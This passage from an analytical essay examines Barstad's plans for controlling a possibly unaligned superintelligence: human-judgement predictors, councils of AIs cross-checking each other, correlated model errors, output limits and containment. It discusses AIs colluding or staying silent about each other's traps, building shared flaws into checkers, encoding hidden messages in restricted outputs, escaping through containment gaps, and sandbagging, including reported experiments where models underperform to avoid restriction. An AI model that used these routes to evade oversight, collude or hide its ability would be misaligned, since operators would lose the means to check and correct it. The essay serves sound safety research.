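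Ought looked closely at nine false claims that judges had accepted. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence behind it. In one argument, the smaller claims showed that Ebert was glad a film was spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that he was glad its political statement was spreading, but he was actually excited by its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations.

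Some of this supports Barstad. The best settings for the full arguments came close to giving every judge a veto, which fits his idea of listening to whoever is hardest to fool. A few true claims got high ratings from nearly everyone, while no false claim did, so it might help to accept only steps that nearly every judge confidently agrees with. The judges were not specialists with an hour for each step, and an AI might have broken the steps down further. But the people who tried to mislead them were human and had only a film review to work with.

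### Predicting what reviewers would say

Ought's judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so Barstad needs software that can predict what particular people would say, not just the average verdict, and that can detect when it cannot predict this. He thinks such software is probably possible, since a common fear about superintelligence is that it would understand people too well. He is somewhat optimistic that people could get it in time.

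Early tests of language models as judges of arguments gave mixed results. GPT-3 and PaLM-2 assessed some aspects of argument quality well, while GPT-3.5 did worse than specialised models at ranking arguments. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do much better. But even excellent results on ordinary arguments would not settle the harder part of the premise, because Barstad needs predictions about arguments that a superintelligence wrote and that perhaps nobody would be willing to show to a person.

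Barstad suggests that the operators could start by testing predictions on human-written arguments, and then move on to harmless-looking AI-written steps, such as pure mathematics. The reviewers could live somewhere without internet access or much contact with the operators until the danger had passed. The operators could also build several predictors that work on different principles and trust them only when they agree.

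Barstad also proposes "Bayes-games", in which two AIs bet against each other on how people will answer. A confident bet earns more if it is right and loses much more if it is wrong, and each AI can point out bets it expects the other to lose. The AIs might also have to predict other measurements, such as eye movements or brain scans, which would give each experiment many more chances to catch them out. Barstad compares this to questioning a witness, because the more questions a liar has to answer, the harder it is to stay consistent.

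An average error rate means little when someone is choosing the cases. Suppose the software wrongly predicts approval for only one bad step in 100,000, which would be excellent on a random sample. An AI that can try out a million bad steps will still find about ten that get through, and it will use those. Tests on human-written arguments would probably miss them, because no human was looking for them. A rival AI might find them, if it is as good at searching and is really trying to win. But when the two AIs disagree about how people would judge such a step, the only way to settle the disagreement is to show the step to a person.

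## Whether AI systems can be compared with each other and limited

When two AIs disagree, the operators learn that at least one of them is wrong. Barstad wants to use this signal almost everywhere, and he treats agreement between AIs as a reason to trust their answers. His slogan is "why not both?", meaning that if two ways of aligning an AI look promising, people should try both, ask the resulting systems the same questions and see whether the answers match.

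He applies the slogan to nearly every choice the operators face. They can give one instance of an AI plenty of background knowledge and another as little as possible. They can let one instance remember earlier requests and reset another. They can ask for an answer, for a program that produces such answers, and for a program that writes programs of that kind. Barstad compares this to the extra confidence mathematicians get from several different proofs of a theorem. In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, he adds that an instance should not know what the operators have asked the others. When an AI suggests changes to a program, the operators should also keep track of what the program would have done without those changes.

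All this is useful only if the systems don't share the same faults. Barstad never lists this independence as an assumption, but he does write that it is harder to make different implementations fail in the same way, especially if different AGIs built them.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose three systems each get 5% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on one question in 8,000 (0.05³). If they share a flaw that makes all three wrong on 2% of questions, they are wrong together at least 160 times as often, even though each system's error rate may still be 5%. Adding more systems with the same flaw can't reduce the share of questions they all get wrong below 2%.

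Independent systems would also tend to give different wrong answers. If each question has ten possible wrong answers and a system that errs gives one of them at random, all three systems would give the same wrong answer about once in 800,000 questions. So when several systems agree on something false, a shared flaw is by far the most likely explanation.

The flaw could be deliberate, which is a serious problem for the two council strategies in *Alignment with argument-networks and assessment-predictions*. In one, the operators ask the original AI to build several new AGI systems based on different approaches to alignment, some of them suggested by people. They run these systems on separate computers, send each request to both the original and the new systems, and look for contradictions. In the other, they ask for one aligned AGI and add it to a council. Either way, the untrusted AI writes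 members of the council that is supposed to check it, and it could build the same flaw into every member. Separate hardware would not prevent this, because the members would not have to communicate, only react in the same way to some rare input.

Barstad would make the AI supply a high-scoring argument for each system it builds, but this safeguard is only as good as the score-function. A more mixed council would be better, and his early notes imagine one where humans do much of the high-level design for some members and AIs help with the implementation. But in his "mainline" scenario, a team may have no equally capable system from anyone else to include.

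### Programs that fail together

Software engineers had a similar hope decades ago. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a voter selects the majority output. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces the idea to 1978. Cost was a major obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with N-version programming again.

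Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions, and the researchers ran each one on a million inputs. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

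*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced these failures to particular mistakes. Some inputs were difficult, and programmers who had made quite different mistakes failed on the same ones. The researchers concluded that minor changes, such as using a different programming language for each version, would probably not help much. Giving two instances of one AI different background knowledge may be a similarly minor change.

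Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Extra versions may still be useful despite the result. Teaching material from the University of Washington suggests that their benefit may be additive but not multiplicative. Each new version may help a little, but people cannot multiply the failure rates together as in the example of the three systems.

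Testing cannot easily show how independent a set of programs is, either. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for extremely reliable software, no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence, because joint failures would be too rare to measure. Barstad's operators would have this problem too, and they would also be unwilling to test the inputs on which they most fear failures.

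### How similar today's language models are

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases in which two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, two closely related models from Meta chose the same wrong answer in 97% of these cases, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company tended to agree more, and more accurate models also had more similar errors. The finding about accuracy is more worrying for Barstad, since he wants to compare systems that are far more capable than any of these.

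Models from competing companies can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

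Some of this agreement is due to the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so researchers should allow for this before concluding that two models are unusually alike. This helps explain the errors, but it doesn't help someone who has already trusted a wrong answer.

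*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, provides the most useful figures for judging Barstad's method. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions, or about one in 60. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only about one question in 170,000, even if the 14 models other than the best one had each been wrong half the time.

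However, Barstad wants to treat any disagreement as suspicious rather than follow the majority. The majority failed on 15.7% of the questions, and on about nine-tenths of those at least one model had the right answer. A rule that required all 15 models to agree would therefore have caught most of the majority's mistakes. It would also have flagged many correct answers, but Barstad's approach can tolerate inefficiency. The rule would not catch mistakes that every model made, and nobody had designed these models to fool the test.

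### Whether the AIs would coordinate

Systems with different faults might still choose to cooperate. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot rely on playing superintelligences off against each other, because sufficiently capable systems could reason about one another and cooperate against their operators. An AI that finds a trap in another's program might not report it, expecting to benefit if both escape human control.

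People often use historical analogies to discuss whether AI systems would keep each other in check. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) responds to a Foresight Institute book whose authors hope that a variety of AIs would provide checks and balances like those in the US constitution. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares humanity to a pre-industrial tribe visited by two industrial nations. A commenter objected that industrial nations in that position did fight each other, and described the Axis powers as a coalition of necessity that would probably have turned on itself after winning. This is not very reassuring, because such a coalition would still have defeated everyone else first.

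The best reply is that Barstad's AIs would be in a much weaker position than nations. The operators decide what each AI knows, whether it remembers anything and whether it can contact the others. They can also reward an AI for exposing a trick and penalise the one that tried it. A conspiracy would then succeed only if every AI kept quiet without being able to agree on it first, and operators can check a flaw once one AI has pointed it out. If 20 AIs each had an independent 90% chance of staying silent, the chance of all 20 staying silent would be only 12%.

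But the calculation again holds only if the AIs decide independently. Twenty copies of one AI might reason the same way and all stay silent without making a deal. The reply also works only if the AIs want the reward on offer. An AI that cares about what happens after it escapes may be willing to lose many points first. So coordination is not inevitable, and the operators can make it harder, but they need AIs that differ in their motives as well as their code.

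### Four kinds of limit

Barstad's case also depends on limiting AIs, which can mean several things:

| Limit | Example | How Barstad treats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capping the AI's overall ability | Keeping it no more capable than a human expert | Does not claim that people can do this |
| Restricting what it may output | Letting it highlight lines of code but not write text | Argues for it |
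| Asking it for narrow programs | Requesting a chess program instead of general advice | Argues for it |
| Containing it | Running it on computers with no outside connection | Mostly assumes it |

Neither the posts nor the early notes claim that people could cap an AI's overall ability. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* calls for AGI that is at least roughly human-level. Withholding information or erasing memories makes it harder for an AI to use its ability against the operators, but doesn't cap that ability. A cap would weaken some of Barstad's checks, because he finds it suspicious if a superintelligence writes muddled code or fails to prove that a narrow program works. A less capable system might do either because it can't do better.

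Barstad imagines a scale of restrictions on an AI's output. At the safe end, people ask the AI only multiplication questions and let it answer only yes or no. At the other end, they connect it to the internet. Even strict limits can let extra information through. Barstad suggests that an AI looking for bugs could give example inputs instead of explanations, but his imaginary friend points out that example inputs can contain text. Highlighting lines of code also carries information. There are about eight trillion ways to highlight five lines in a 1,000-line program, so a thousand such reports could encode roughly 900 words.

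That is still much safer than letting the AI talk freely. But under the plan the AI would mostly write programs, and it can put far more into a whole program than into a few highlights. Barstad suggests having the AI describe the parts of a program and having other programs, already checked, write the code. This would leave less of the AI's own code in the result, provided the description itself wasn't a trap.

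Asking an AI to write narrow programs limits the programs but not the AI. The friend also doubts that narrow programs can do the jobs that matter, since predicting human judgement may require something close to general intelligence. Early AI researchers wrote explicit rules by hand and struggled with the messiness of the real world. Barstad replies that a superintelligence could write far more sophisticated rules. He is "somewhat optimistic", but admits he has no watertight argument.

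### Containment and ordinary mistakes

Barstad says much less about whether containment will work. In the unfinished draft, he recommends "siloed" computers that have no internet access, share no memory sticks with other computers, and are perhaps shielded against radio signals. In his early notes, he adds that security-minded staff should approve each request and answer, but he considers such measures mostly outside his subject.

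An ordinary mistake can break containment even if the AI never tries to escape. Suppose operators test an AI's hacking skills on a network they tell it is simulated, but someone has misconfigured the computer and left it connected to the internet. The AI could break into a real company's systems while trying to do what the operators asked.

A computer with no network hardware would prevent that accident, but other gaps are harder to spot. In his early notes, Barstad raises the possibility that an AI could recover supposedly deleted data from an earlier instance, or learn something from how long the computer takes to read its memory.

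Recovered data would also undermine comparison, because instances that the operators believed were separate could leave each other messages. The operators would have to avoid such mistakes through many rounds of requests, possibly with a system that was looking for them.

### Whether the AIs are trying

Comparing AI systems and limiting them both depend on the AIs doing their best on every request. A rival AI is of little use if it notices a trick and says nothing. Asking an AI for the clearest program it can write doesn't help much if it chooses to write a less clear one. In the search for wiggle room, an AI that could argue convincingly for both sides might argue for only one, and the operators would wrongly conclude that the rules were strict enough.

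When the friend asks how to ensure that the AIs make this effort, Barstad leaves it "as an exercise to the reader", with an upside-down smiley. He says elsewhere that he has thought about the problem a good deal. The draft suggests that he wants the AIs to be myopic, meaning that each would care only about its score on the current request and so would have no reason to hold back now to gain something later.

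An AI that tries earnestly every time is hard to tell apart from one with longer-term plans. The second AI might also try hard during training, so that nobody changes it, and hold back only on the few requests that matter to it. Until then, both would get the same scores. Barstad acknowledges that the search for suitable AIs could also fail because training might settle on systems that score fairly well but never learn to try earnestly every time.

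Barstad admits that an AI might also sandbag, either on all tasks or only on certain types. Most of the series avoids the first possibility by assuming that people know the system is superintelligent and contained it early. But the friend points out that people might never try to contain a system whose ability they had underestimated. Sandbagging could therefore undermine containment as well as the later checks.

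Experiments have shown that language models can deliberately do badly on tests, sometimes without being told to, when the information they have suggests that a good result would lead people to restrict them. Further training often recovers the hidden ability, but attempts to detect this sandbagging from a model's behaviour have had mixed results.

The operators could test for effort by planting flaws they already know about and seeing how many the AI finds. This would expose an AI that wasn't trying, unless it could recognise the planted flaws. Competition might work better, because one AI can earn points by reporting a flaw that another leaves unreported. Barstad writes in a later comment that he needs at least one of the AIs to try its best, not all of them. The operators wouldn't have to know which one, because they could check what it found.

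This makes the assumption much weaker, though by how much depends on how different the AIs are. Suppose each of five AIs has a 50% chance of searching in earnest. If those chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one does. If all five came from the same training process and would hold back for the same reason, the chance is still 50%.
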